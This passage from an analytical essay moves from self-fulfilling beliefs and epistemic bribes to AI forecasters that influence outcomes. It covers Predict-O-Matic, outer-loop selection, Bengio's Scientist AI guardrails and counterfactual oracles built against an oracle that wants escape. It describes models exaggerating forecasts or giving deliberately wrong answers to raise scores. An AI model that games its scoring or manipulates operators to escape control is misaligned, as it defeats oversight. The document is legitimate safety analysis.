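Emily's expected total Brier penalty is 1 + 3x − 1.5x², where x is her credence that there is a child in front of her. The penalty is highest when she fully believes what she can see. If she denies that the child exists, all ten other children come out, and her beliefs about them are perfectly accurate. Greaves called this an "epistemic bribe".

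Changing the measure of accuracy doesn't solve the problem. Under the logarithmic score, Emily wouldn't lower her belief in the child to zero, because the penalty for being certain of a falsehood is infinite. But she could still cut her expected penalty from 6.9 to 4.2 by lowering that belief to about 0.06. Konek and Levinstein note that any accuracy measure allows a profitable bribe.

### Causal and evidential advice

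Evidential decision theory weighs each outcome by its probability given that you perform the act, while causal decision theory weighs it by how likely the act would be to bring it about. In Greaves's three cases, the belief both causes the outcome and is evidence for it, so the two theories agree. Both recommend 0 or 1 in Leap, 0.5 in Promotion and 0 in Imps.

The evidential and causal versions disagree when a belief is evidence for something it doesn't cause. Suppose the ten children decided yesterday whether to come out, after a reliable brain scan predicted how confident Emily would be today that the child in front of her exists. If she denies that the child exists, that is still strong evidence that the others are coming out, so on the evidential version she should deny it. But her belief can no longer influence them, so on the causal version she should believe what she sees.

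This has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put £1 million in a closed box if he predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if he predicted that you would also take an open box containing £1,000. Evidential decision theory recommends taking just the closed box, since people who do so usually get the £1 million. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, since your choice can't change what is already in the closed box.

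Leap also changes if a prediction replaces the causal link. Suppose a machine predicted how confident Bob would be that a box contains a coin, then put one in with that probability. Under the evidential version, he should still be certain one way or the other. Under the causal version, if he now thinks the chance is 70%, he can stay 70% confident, because changing his mind can't change what is in the box. On this version, a bribe gives him a reason to change his belief if the belief affects the outcome, but not if the bribe depends on a past prediction.

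### Can accuracy require incoherent beliefs?

Also in 2013, Michael Caie argued that pursuing accuracy can require a person to break the laws of probability. He preferred examples with beliefs that refer to themselves, but Carr gives a physical version. Your yoga teacher, who is never wrong, tells you that you will manage a handstand if your confidence in succeeding is at most 0.5, and fail if it is higher. You need a degree of belief in success and another in failure.

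| Belief in success | Belief in failure | Total error if you succeed | Total error if you fail | Total error if you adopt these beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.250 | 1.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 1.125 |

You get the lowest possible error, 0.25, by believing in success to degree 0.5 and in failure to degree 0. You then succeed, so your belief about failure is exactly right, but the two degrees add up to 0.5 instead of 1. If they must add up to 1, the lowest possible error is 0.5, from believing in each to degree 0.5.

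Joyce's argument would count against the incoherent pair, because 0.75 and 0.25 are closer to the truth whether you succeed or fail. But if you adopted 0.75 and 0.25, you would fail and your error would be 1.125. Joyce compares the two pairs with the outcome held fixed, but here switching from one pair to the other changes the outcome.

### Beliefs should fit the world

Konek and Levinstein reply with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list, followed by a detective who writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and he buys margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping. If the detective writes down butter when he bought margarine, the mistake is in her notes. Philosophers call this a difference in "direction of fit". The man should make his basket match the list, while the detective should make her notes match the basket.

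We should judge an act by what it brings about, but a belief by how well it matches the world. Konek and Levinstein therefore distinguish the act of coming to hold a belief from the state of holding it. If Emily wants only accuracy, taking the bribe is her best act, but it puts her in an irrational state.

A belief, judged as a state, is irrational if, given your evidence, you should consider some other belief more accurate with the world as it is. Once Emily has taken the bribe, she should think that a belief of 1 in all eleven children would have no error. Switching to it wouldn't help her, because each of the ten would then have only a 50% chance of coming out and her expected error would be 5. She is still irrational, because she should be able to see that her beliefs about the garden are wrong.

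On this test, Bob may have any degree of confidence, Alice's must be 0.5, and Emily must believe the child is there, because these are the fixed points in their cases. Judging the state therefore favors the beliefs that correspond to performatively stable reports, while judging the act favors those that correspond to performatively optimal ones. If there is no fixed point, every belief fails the test. Konek and Levinstein accept this because they think the world can put people in situations where they can't be rational.

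They also argue that choosing beliefs for the accuracy they produce is practical reasoning, even when accuracy is all you want. Someone who wants only accuracy might have reason to build a particle collider or read her sister's diary, but not doing so doesn't make her beliefs irrational. In their variant of Imps, Emily can lose her belief in the child by flipping either of two mental switches. The first brings the other children out, and the second leaves each of them with a 50% chance of coming out. Either switch leaves her with the same belief about the child, so that belief alone doesn't determine how much accuracy the act produces.

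Konek and Levinstein's test alone doesn't rule out Emily's bribe. After taking it, she gives probability 0 to there being a child in front of her, so by her own calculation that belief is perfectly accurate. They therefore add a principle that if her beliefs disagree with chances she knows, she should use the chances to estimate accuracy. They concede that this principle isn't fully general, because someone could also gain accuracy by adopting false beliefs about the chances themselves. So I think they rule out the bribe mainly by appealing to the evidence, and only a little by measuring accuracy.

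Selim Berker objects to the bribe for a different reason. John Rawls complained that utilitarianism ignores "the separateness of persons", because it lets gains to some people outweigh losses to others. Berker makes a similar complaint about ignoring the separateness of propositions. In his view, gaining ten accurate beliefs about the summerhouse doesn't justify being wrong about a child in plain view.

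This objection can't be the whole answer, because Leap involves only one belief, so there is no other belief to trade off against it. Carr discusses a similar case, in which your teacher tells you that your chance of managing a handstand equals your confidence that you will. She gives three reasons why a belief of 0.5 can be perfectly rational, even though certainty either way would be more accurate. First, you might have good evidence, perhaps from a brain scan, that you are the kind of person who stays uncertain in such situations. Second, what the teacher tells you favors neither success nor failure, so it seems reasonable to be equally confident of each. Third, it would be odd if the same evidence supported certainty of success and certainty of failure but nothing in between.

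### Can accuracy still justify the laws of probability?

If we shouldn't judge beliefs by their effects, it becomes harder to explain why accuracy supports the laws of probability. Carr presents this as a dilemma. If we count the effects of beliefs, accuracy sometimes favours beliefs that break those laws, as Caie found. If we ignore the effects, we keep the laws, but we may have to recommend beliefs that we know are less accurate than others the person could have had. Carr ignores the effects and gives up the claim that rational belief aims at accuracy.

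Carr's handstand case shows a problem with ignoring how a change in belief affects the outcome. Suppose your credence that you'll succeed is 0.5, and you consider becoming certain. If you ignore the effect of the change, you give success a 50% chance, so certainty has an expected error of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for staying where you are. But you know that if you became certain, your error would be zero. Carr concludes that 0.5 can't be the expected error of anyone's actual belief. It is how far the number 1 is from the truth, on average, across worlds that include many where you don't hold that belief. She asks why a person who wants to be accurate should care about that average.

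Joyce replies to Caie by separating acts from states. If you faced a future Newcomb problem, a causal decision theorist would advise you now to take a pill that will make you leave the £1,000 behind, but would still call it irrational to leave it behind when the time comes. Similarly, adopting incoherent beliefs before the yoga teacher's handstand may be a good idea, even though having them is a bad state to be in. Carr answers that this distinction doesn't help when confidence equals chance. Being certain of success is then a perfectly good state, so the only possible complaint is about how you got there, and the accuracy-seeking advice recommends getting there that way.

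Konek and Levinstein respond that we should value accuracy only if it comes about in the right way. Suppose you want to give your partner a birthday present she will like. You could buy her socks and slip her a pill that makes her want socks, which would match the present to her wishes more reliably than guessing what she wants. Most people would still say a good present-buyer pays attention to their partner's wishes. Similarly, a good believer fits her beliefs to the world.

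I think this reply can save Joyce's argument if we state openly that the argument assumes we are comparing two sets of beliefs as descriptions of the same world. If your beliefs don't affect what they are about, as with rain, the better description is also the one that would leave you more accurate, so the assumption makes no difference. In cases like Caie's, where they do, it doesn't follow that you would be more accurate if your beliefs obeyed the laws of probability. You still have a reason to obey those laws if you want a faithful description, but not if you only want a low error. Carr (2019) likewise holds that the accuracy arguments for these laws and for conditionalization succeed only with theories that leave out the consequences of believing.

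Some beliefs affect their own accuracy as a matter of logic, which is a problem for defending the laws of probability on logical grounds. The defense is that incoherent beliefs are further from the truth than some alternative in every logically possible world, whereas the effect of your confidence on a handstand is just a fact about your body. But if you aren't sure how confident you are about rain, you would always be more accurate if you were right about your own confidence. The same defense would therefore rule out ever being unsure what you believe, and Carr points out that people can have good evidence that they don't know their own minds perfectly.

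### Predicting your own decisions

Everyone has some beliefs that help make themselves true, though most people can't clear a chasm just by believing they will. If you decide to go to a party, you normally come to believe that you will go, and your decision makes the belief true. Some philosophers hold that you can't intend to do something without believing you will do it.

Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn denied that people can have probabilities for their own acts while deciding between them. One argument uses bets. Suppose you are deciding whether to go to a party and don't much mind either way. Someone offers you a ticket that pays £100 if you go. You would pay £10 or £60 for it, because you can buy the ticket and then go. So the price you would pay doesn't show how likely you thought you were to go. Levi also worried that if you were sure you would choose rationally, you would give probability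 zero to every option you considered worse, and could then hardly regard those options as open to you.

Joyce and Alan Hájek disagreed, arguing that you can predict your own acts while deliberating. As with the man who never gambles, a belief can exist even if betting on it would disturb it. If you have turned down every invitation this year, your friends can reasonably put your chance of accepting the next one at 5%, and it would be strange if you became unable to agree with them as soon as you started deciding whether to go. In his 2002 reply to Levi, Joyce held that a belief about what you will do can provide evidence for itself, so your earlier evidence doesn't limit you to one answer. This makes deciding rather like Leap, where any degree of confidence would turn out to be justified.

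I find Joyce and Hájek more convincing, but Levi and Spohn were right that predicting your own decision is unlike predicting someone else's. Your friends have to rely on your record to predict whether you will go to the party, but you can make that record a poor guide by going.

The dispute matters for the evidential version of epistemic decision theory, which uses the probability of each outcome given that you hold a particular belief. The usual formula for this divides by the probability that you hold that belief. Carr notes that if you are certain of your own beliefs, you give probability zero to holding any others. The formula then divides by zero, so the evidential expected accuracy of every alternative is undefined.

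### Choosing among beliefs that would come true

Abram Demski describes fixed-point decision theory (FixDT), which makes such beliefs the basis of all choice. The agent first finds the beliefs that would be accurate if it held them, which are the solutions of f(q) = q. It then adopts the one that leads to the outcome it values most. Ordinary actions are a special case. Suppose an agent's arm goes up whenever it is certain that the arm will go up, and stays down whenever it is certain that it won't. Either belief would be accurate if held, so the agent raises its arm by adopting the belief that it will go up.

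Here is what each approach recommends in Greaves's cases, if Bob wants to get across and Alice wants to be promoted:

| Case | Most accurate, counting effects | Konek and Levinstein's test | FixDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leap: Bob's confidence in clearing the chasm | 0 or 1 | Any | 1 |
| Promotion: Alice's confidence in promotion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Imps: Emily's confidence in the child | 0 | 1 | 1 |

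FixDT doesn't allow wishful thinking in general. Alice would be guaranteed a promotion if she were certain that she wouldn't get it, but she would then be wrong, so FixDT rules that belief out. It also rules out Emily's bribe. Preferences matter only when several beliefs would be correct, as in Leap. Carr mentions that William James discussed this kind of case in 1896 as an example of practical reasons for belief. James pointed out that the believer and the doubter would both turn out to be right, but only the believer would survive.

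An agent needs more than ordinary learning to choose a belief this way. If Bob is 30% confident and jumps many times over a safety net, he will clear the gap on about 30% of his attempts. Because that record matches his belief, it won't lead him to become certain. He would have to notice that his confidence affects the result, work out that certainty would also be correct, and then adopt it because he wants to get across. In cases like Caie's, where the outcome changes abruptly at a threshold, there may be no correct belief for an agent using FixDT to choose.

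A person can also hold a belief that is a fixed point without having chosen it for that reason. Suppose two people are about to jump Bob's chasm, both certain that they will clear it. One has jumped gaps of this width many times and has never thought about how her confidence affects the jump. The other has considered every belief that would prove correct if she held it, and adopted this one because she wants to reach the far side. Both are right, and both would report a probability of 1 under any proper scoring rule.

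Now suppose a film crew puts up a safety net and offers each of them £10,000 to fall. If the second jumper follows FixDT and wants the money, she will become certain she will fall, and she will be right again. The first jumper may want the money just as much, but she will still expect to clear the gap, because her belief came from her past jumps, which the offer doesn't change.

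## Does training a machine to predict give it a stake in outcomes?

The first jumper's confidence came only from her past jumps, so offering her money to fall didn't change it. Developers similarly fit a language model's predictions to existing text, at least in the first stage of training. Whether this can give the model a stake in outcomes depends partly on what the training rewards and partly on what the model does in situations the training never covered.

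### Next-token training as a scoring rule

A language model reads part of a text and gives a probability to each token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Training adjusts the model to raise the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This logarithm is called the logarithmic score. The scores for all the tokens in a document add up to the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the whole document.

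Suppose 70% of the sentences in the training text that begin "The central bank raised interest" continue with "rates". If we group all other continuations together, a model that gives "rates" a probability of 0.6 has an average score of −0.632 on these sentences. At 0.7 its average is −0.611, and at 0.8 it is −0.639. Training therefore moves the probability towards 0.7, as expected under a strictly proper rule.

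The training sentences stay the same whatever the model predicts. In the notation of the petrol example, f(p) is 0.7 for every report, so the slope f′(p) and the influence term f′(p)g(p) are zero in every update. The model can still learn from the text that depositors often withdraw their money after newspapers predict a bank run. But it learns this about other forecasters, and no update rewards it for a change that its own prediction caused.

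Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. They argue that a classifier trained on the logarithmic score has no such preference, but would if its developers gave one class double weight. Doubling the weight on "rates" would bias the model's best report, moving it from 0.70 to 0.82, but the model still couldn't make more of the sentences end in "rates".

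### Where the influence term enters

Suppose the newspaper replaces its petrol forecaster with a machine. As before, a published forecast of p makes the probability of a shortage 0.6 + 0.3(p − 0.6). The newspaper's archive covers years in which it published 0.5 every week, and there was a shortage in 57% of those weeks. Even if the newspaper always uses the quadratic score, the machine's final report depends on the training procedure:

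| Training procedure | Influence term | Final report | True probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the archive once | Absent | 0.57 | 0.591 |
| Refit repeatedly to new data | Absent | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Adjust after each live outcome, treating the outcome as given | Absent | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Reinforcement learning on live scores | Present | 0.675 | 0.6225 |

A machine that learns only from the archive reports 0.57, which becomes slightly wrong once the newspaper publishes it. If the newspaper keeps refitting the machine, its reports approach the fixed point. The machine's forecasts then affect its training data, but each round of fitting takes the latest data as given, so it never rewards the machine for having changed them. Language models move into this group as the web fills with text that earlier models wrote or influenced.

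The third procedure adjusts the machine after every week. At a report of 0.6, a shortage pushes the report up with a strength of 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, and a week without one pushes it down with a strength of 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. Shortages happen 60% of the time at that report, so the pushes cancel on average and the report stays at 0.6. Treutlein and Hudson describe this as a "stop-gradient", after an instruction in machine-learning software to treat a number in a calculation as a constant when working out how to improve the result. Here the probability of a shortage is treated as a constant, although the report helped to determine it.

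Reinforcement learning tries different reports and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, whatever the reason for their scores. A report of 0.675 scores slightly higher on average than a report of 0.6, so the machine learns to exaggerate. Reinforcement learning compares reports that led to different outcomes, whereas the third procedure calculates how a different report would have changed the score if the outcome had stayed the same.

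Treutlein and Hudson prove that with small enough steps, stop-gradient updates settle at a nearby fixed point wherever the slope of the reaction is below 1. Complete refitting also needs the slope to be above −1. The slope was −2 for the candidate who lost two votes for every extra vote in the forecast, so a forecaster who kept publishing the previous result never settled. A forecaster who starts at 60% and moves only a fifth of the way towards each result publishes 56%, 54.4% and then 53.8%, approaching the correct forecast of 53⅓%.

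If there are several fixed points, the starting point and the procedure determine which one the machine reaches. In the bank-run example, a machine that starts at 0.7 will settle at 0.9, and the bank will probably fail. Training gave the machine no reason to prefer failure to survival, but it also did nothing to prevent failure. Treutlein and Hudson conclude that the safest machines would predict only things they can't influence.

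No-regret learning, another method for repeated forecasts, also leads to fixed points if regret is measured on the outcomes that the forecaster's own reports produced. Regret is how far a forecaster's total score falls short of the best rival's. In Treutlein and Hudson's version, the rival reports the true probability each week and is scored on those outcomes. If the machine publishes 0.675, the rival reports 0.6225 and scores 0.0055 points a week more on average. If the machine publishes 0.6, the rival can't beat it. Treutlein and Hudson prove, under mild conditions, that average regret shrinks to zero if and only if average prediction error does. If the rival were instead scored on the outcomes that its own report would have produced, the machine would have a regret of 0.0045 a week at 0.6 and would have to exaggerate to eliminate it.

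### Language models rewarded by the Brier score

Researchers have recently begun to train language models to forecast events. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Benjamin Turtel and colleagues gave a fairly small model questions from a prediction market, along with news headlines, and rewarded it for accurate probabilities. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), by Nikhil Chandak and colleagues, does something similar with computer-generated questions based on news stories.

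Both use reinforcement learning, but on events that were already over. The model's reports couldn't change what had happened, so for our purposes this is the same as fitting a model to historical data. If developers ran the same algorithm on open questions, and traders or officials read the forecasts, it would start to reward the model for influencing outcomes.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by Mehul Damani and colleagues, describes models trained to give an answer and a probability that the answer is correct. The model controls the event it forecasts because it chooses the answer. Suppose its best answer has a 60% chance of being correct. If it gives that answer and reports 0.6, its expected squared error is 0.24. It could reduce the error to zero by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting a probability of zero. The employee who sabotages her firm's product has the same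 incentive, and the remedy is the same. Damani and colleagues add a point for a correct answer, so the best answer has an expected reward of 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36, while the deliberately wrong answer earns zero.

### The Parable of Predict-O-Matic

Leaving the influence term out of the training doesn't guarantee that the finished machine will ignore its influence. In Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a company's staff discuss whether their general-purpose prediction machine will make self-fulfilling prophecies. An engineer explains that the machine doesn't separate its prediction from the observation it expects, so the probability of the observation given the prediction is the probability of an event given itself, which is one.

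John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that such a machine probably wouldn't know which prediction it was about to make. Its model of the world might include the Predict-O-Matic, but it would have no special awareness that this was itself. Similarly, a neuroscience student has to learn about brains by observation even though she has one. Maxwell offered a prize for showing what would go wrong with a machine like this.

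Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, objected that training favours simple models. If a machine has to model itself to predict the data, it will contain two descriptions of how it makes predictions, one in its prediction machinery and one in its model of the world. A simpler machine would use the same machinery for both, and so would identify itself with the Predict-O-Matic. Maxwell answered that a compression program has no special advantage in compressing its own source code. Neither had experiments to settle this. Hubinger's argument depends on the data containing enough about the machine, a condition that is much easier to meet now that people write so much about language models.

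Lukas Finnveden suggested that the answer depends on the training data. If the machine's predictions affect the data later used to evaluate it, training will favour any version that happens to find fixed points, because its predictions come true. He agreed that the machine probably won't behave this way if developers train it only on data it can't affect and then freeze it.

Demski added a case in which the machine reaches a fixed point without anyone searching for one. A person often asks the machine what he will do, and tends to do what it predicts if he can. His behaviour becomes a little more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and his behaviour becomes more regular still. If the machine learns to anticipate this process, it may immediately make a prediction close to the one the process would eventually reach. Demski therefore thought there was no sharp line between reaching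 a fixed point by accident and searching for one.

### An outer loop that rewards influence

Developers usually try several training procedures and keep the one with the best results. This selection can bring back an incentive to influence the outcome, even when each procedure left it out. Suppose the newspaper runs two machines in separate cities. One settles at 0.6, while the other has a programming error that makes it publish 0.675. Neither procedure rewards influence, but the faulty machine gets the higher average score, so the newspaper will keep it if it selects by score.

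David Krueger and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). In their simplest test, one action slightly reduced a learner's immediate reward but improved its situation at the next step. Training rewarded only the current step, so the learner had no reason to choose that action. But learners often came to choose it after the researchers added an outer loop that periodically replaced weaker learners with copies of stronger ones.

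Another simulation involved a website that learned to predict which articles its users would click on, while the users changed in response to what it showed them. With a strong outer loop, the system improved its predictions partly by changing its users. Moving learners between environments removed the incentive in the simple test, because a learner no longer benefited from the changes it had made. These simulations were small, so they show that selection can restore the incentive, but not how often it does so in the training of large models.

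Treutlein and Hudson make the same point about a search for the best learning algorithm. If the search ranks algorithms by their total score over a long run of live predictions, it will select one that maximises S(p, f(p)), even if every candidate was supposed to have a stop-gradient.

### Different forecasters with the same training score

Even with fixed data and no outer loop, training does not settle what the machine will do afterward. Three machines could have learned the newspaper's archive equally well. The first repeats the frequency in its data and publishes 0.57. The second allows for drivers' reactions and publishes the forecast that will be correct, 0.60. The third also allows for their reactions but publishes the forecast with the highest expected score, 0.675. Nothing in the archive distinguishes them, because no report could affect a week that was already over.

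The third machine's habit is more complicated than those of the first two and gives it no advantage on the archive. That is a reason to think the third machine less likely, but it doesn't rule it out. Treutlein and Hudson warn that even when the incentives are right on the training examples, the machine may have learned to pursue a different objective on new ones.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger and colleagues including Treutlein and Hudson, studies what a language model might do when a prompt takes it beyond its training text. They argue that because prediction is such a simple objective, training a model to pursue it is the easiest problem of its kind they know of. But they also describe a danger that arises even if the predictor has no stake in outcomes. If someone asks for a research paper dated many years in the future, an accurate predictor may infer that an AI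 system would probably have written it, and so produce what that system would write. If that system would want to deceive its readers, the paper will be deceptive, even though the predictor is only describing what it expects.

### Consequence-invariant training

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) offer the most detailed reply to these worries in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Many of them work at LawZero, a nonprofit led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They propose a machine, the Scientist AI, that would estimate how likely statements are to be true given a fixed set of data. To discourage it from imitating the people who wrote the data, they would label most text as something a person said. For example, a flat-earther's article would count as evidence that he wrote it, and the machine would have to estimate separately whether the earth is flat.

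They call training consequence-invariant if it never favours a predictor because of what happens, or would happen, once people use its answers. This condition applies to the objective, the updates and the choice of which version to keep, so it excludes the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues studied. The machine can still learn to predict consequences, including those of publishing its own forecasts. If developers later observe those consequences, they can add them to the data for a new training run, but not to the current one. One suggested design also uses a stop-gradient, so that errors in predictions about the future can't change the machine's beliefs about the past.

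The formal definition relies on relabelling the future. Let σ be any relabelling that leaves the past alone and swaps only futures that were equally likely to begin with. For any predictor Q, let σQ be the predictor that treats the relabelled futures as Q treats the originals. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

ν(σQ₂ | σQ₁) = ν(Q₂ | Q₁),

where ν is the probability that an update turns the first predictor into the second. The objective must also give Q and σQ the same value. If training rewarded a predictor for making a fair coin land heads, swapping heads and tails would reverse the reward, and the condition would fail.

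Bengio and colleagues give an example of what this kind of symmetry rules out. A number goes up or down by one at each step, and its chance of going up equals the published forecast if that forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in that range is self-fulfilling. If a predictor's forecasts are mirror-symmetric between up and down, and it gives a 70% chance of a rise when the number is at 3, it must give a 30% chance of a rise at −3. It therefore can't steer the number to 5 from both places, because it would have to give a rise more than a 50% chance at each.

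They point out that the predictor could still steer the number to zero, because pushing down from 3 and up from −3 respects the symmetry between up and down. The symmetry also allows a preference for predictability. A predictor could give a 75% chance of a rise at 3 and a 25% chance at −3, making each step as predictable as it can without favouring up over down. The developers have to rely on the ban on feedback from live outcomes to rule out this preference.

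The definition applies to the training and doesn't require every intermediate predictor to be symmetrical, since a randomly initialised network almost never is. Bengio and colleagues prove that a perfect reasoner with the same data and starting assumptions would give invariant answers. They concede that outsiders would find it hard to check whether a training process is invariant, and they leave the exact relationship between the ban on feedback and the formal definition to later work.

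### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

Even without a reward for influence, training could accidentally produce a dangerous predictor. Bengio and colleagues try to bound the chance of this. Their design puts a guardrail of ordinary program code around the predictor. Before releasing an answer, the guardrail gets the predictor's estimate of how much the release would raise the odds of a specified harm, and it withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would still raise the odds of harm by more than a chosen limit.

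The argument concerns harms that require many coordinated mistakes. To bring one about, the predictor would have to underestimate the danger again and again, in a consistent way, while remaining accurate enough elsewhere to have a good training score. Bengio and colleagues group predictors into bands with similar scores. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training multiplies that share in any band. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most

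C × R.

No band can have a dangerous share above C × R after training, so the average over all the bands can't exceed C × R either. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. With the same R and a C of a billion, the bound is 1, which is no limit at all because no probability can exceed 1.

The argument therefore depends on why R and C should be small. For R, Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 dangerous messages for each of 100 users. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the number is this small only because the example does. If a single blind spot caused all 10,000 mistakes, and 1% of the predictors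 had it, R would be at least 1%. They acknowledge in an appendix that the rarity can disappear if harmful errors follow the directions in which predictors with similar scores vary most.

For C, they argue that consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, so it could make them more common only through an accidental link with something that does affect training, such as accuracy. In an earlier talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) argued that predictors with goals of their own fill an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors. The 2026 theorem separates this claim about rarity from the claim that training doesn't select for the rare predictors, which it assumes without proving.

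R is also very hard to measure in the best bands, where it matters. Random networks almost never predict as well as trained ones, so nobody could estimate the dangerous share in those bands by drawing networks at random and inspecting them. Bengio and colleagues suggest that sampling methods from statistical physics may help.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee concerns harm from misaligned goals in the predictor. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, people who misuse accurate answers, malicious selection of the training data, or interactions between several predictors. It measures danger by the ideal reasoner's beliefs, which could be wrong if the data were poor. Bengio and colleagues must also assume that a guardrail using those beliefs would be safe over a whole series of answers, since many individually acceptable risks can add up to a large one.

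Their design still leaves a choice between self-fulfilling forecasts. For the bank, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would all be correct. The surrounding code selects one by explicit rules that people can inspect, perhaps picking the forecast with the lowest risk of harm. The system as a whole now has a stake in whether the bank survives, even though the predictor has none.

Bengio has qualified the picture of an indifferent predictor. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the host asked whether the core idea was an AI that cares no more about the world than a weather model cares about the weather. Bengio partly agreed, but said that he could have explained the plan better and that the next step was to build agents on the same principles. For example, an agent could choose actions using the predictor's estimates of how likely each one is to achieve a user's goal without causing harm.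 He described even the guardrail as "a kind of agentic thing", because it decides whether to release an answer.

Critics have focused on this step from predictor to agent. A firm with honest forecasts of 60% for campaign A and 10% for campaign B needs only one more line of code to run the better campaign, and the complete system then pursues sales. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that the guarantee in Bengio's wider programme holds only for a predictor without such additions, and that keeping it that way is a matter of governance. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* suggests that a successful Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as an agent. The new paper agrees that agents built around the predictor need a separate safety case, so this objection makes the theorem less useful but does not refute it. Wiblin, who conducted the interview in April 2026, also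 reports the criticism that the approach may be less solid in practice and may arrive too late to matter.

Nobody has yet tested the central claim. Bengio and colleagues present a theory and leave experiments to future work. Fornasiere and colleagues say that LawZero is evaluating the components at increasing scales. In the interview, Bengio described plans to train small models from scratch, continue training existing ones, and check whether they become more honest without losing ability. Continuing to train existing models is cheaper, but he said the mathematical guarantees would not apply because they require training from a random start.

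The paper explains how an experiment could count against the theory. Researchers would train many predictors, pick out those with nearly equal scores and search them for dangerous ones. If they found many, R or C would have to be larger than the argument requires. Finding none could mean that dangerous predictors are rare or that the search missed them.

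## Can a forecaster be left with nothing to choose?

Nobody can yet inspect a trained predictor and rule out hidden goals, so some designers assume it has them and try to keep it from advancing them. A predictor with the hidden goal of making a bank fail can do little to cause the failure if its reward doesn't depend on what readers do, if its report barely changes the published forecast, or if a fixed rule determines what it reports.

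### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

In AI safety, an oracle is a machine that affects the world only by answering questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, imagine an extremely intelligent one that wants to escape its operators' control and knows a message that would persuade them to release it. Their "counterfactual oracle" would gain nothing by sending that message. It works like this:

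1. The operators ask a question that a computer can settle later, such as whether a city's petrol stations will run dry this week.
2. The oracle writes its answer, and a random draw determines whether anyone will read it.
3. Usually, the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.
4. Occasionally, the system erases the answer unread, waits for the outcome, and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule.

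The reward is E × S(p, i), where E is 1 if the system erases the answer and 0 if people read it. Let e be the probability of erasure, and q₀ the probability of a shortage when nobody reads a forecast. The expected reward for a report of p is then e × S(p, q₀). The reaction function doesn't appear because the oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its forecast. Its best report is therefore q₀.

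In the earlier petrol example, a forecaster rewarded by the quadratic score did best to report 0.675. Suppose the probability is 0.5 if the newspaper prints nothing, and the system erases one forecast in fifty. Reporting 0.5 then gives an expected reward of 0.0100, while reporting 0.675 gives only 0.0088. The oracle would get no reward for a message that persuaded its readers to release it. This holds as long as the oracle can't tamper with the automatic scorer and cares only about its reward for the current question.

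The drawback is that the published answer can be wrong. When the newspaper prints 0.5, the probability of a shortage rises to 0.57. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed the same gap by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on the erased predictions but not on the ones people read. A prediction of 10.5 would have been correct for that company, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but the training did not push the network towards it.

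The oracle also learns slowly, because only erased answers produce feedback. With one erasure in fifty, a weekly forecaster gets feedback about once a year. The operators must also find out the true outcome after an erasure, even though they haven't seen the answer. If they asked whether a medical treatment will work, for example, they must still test it. They must not consult a second oracle instead, because the first would predict this, and its best answer would describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's forecast.

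The operators can ask many questions at once and add up the scores. They can also ask for the most likely outcome together with its probability, though under the quadratic score the oracle could do best by naming an impossible outcome and giving it probability zero. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this with a rule whose expected score for an honest report rises with the probability q, for example as q². The preference for predictability then leads the oracle to name the most likely outcome.

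### Erasing answers only in the oracle's model

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes a version that doesn't waste any answers. The oracle learns a model of the real world from its records, then makes a copy of the model in which people always see a blank screen. It works out which answer would best predict events in the copy and displays that answer on the real screen.

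Real people never see a blank screen, so the records don't show what they would do if they saw one. Holtman suggests learning from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which told them as little about the current question as a blank screen would. The random erasures in the original design, which are a form of exploration, solve the same problem.

Holtman wants such an oracle partly for its warnings. Someone who asks about future dangers hopes people will act on the prediction and make it false, but an oracle rewarded for being right has a reason to phrase its answer so that it comes true. In the COVID-19 example, where the government acts on any forecast above one half, no single public forecast could be correct. A counterfactual oracle would report that an outbreak is certain, and the government would then act and prevent it, so the forecast would be false but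 useful as a warning.

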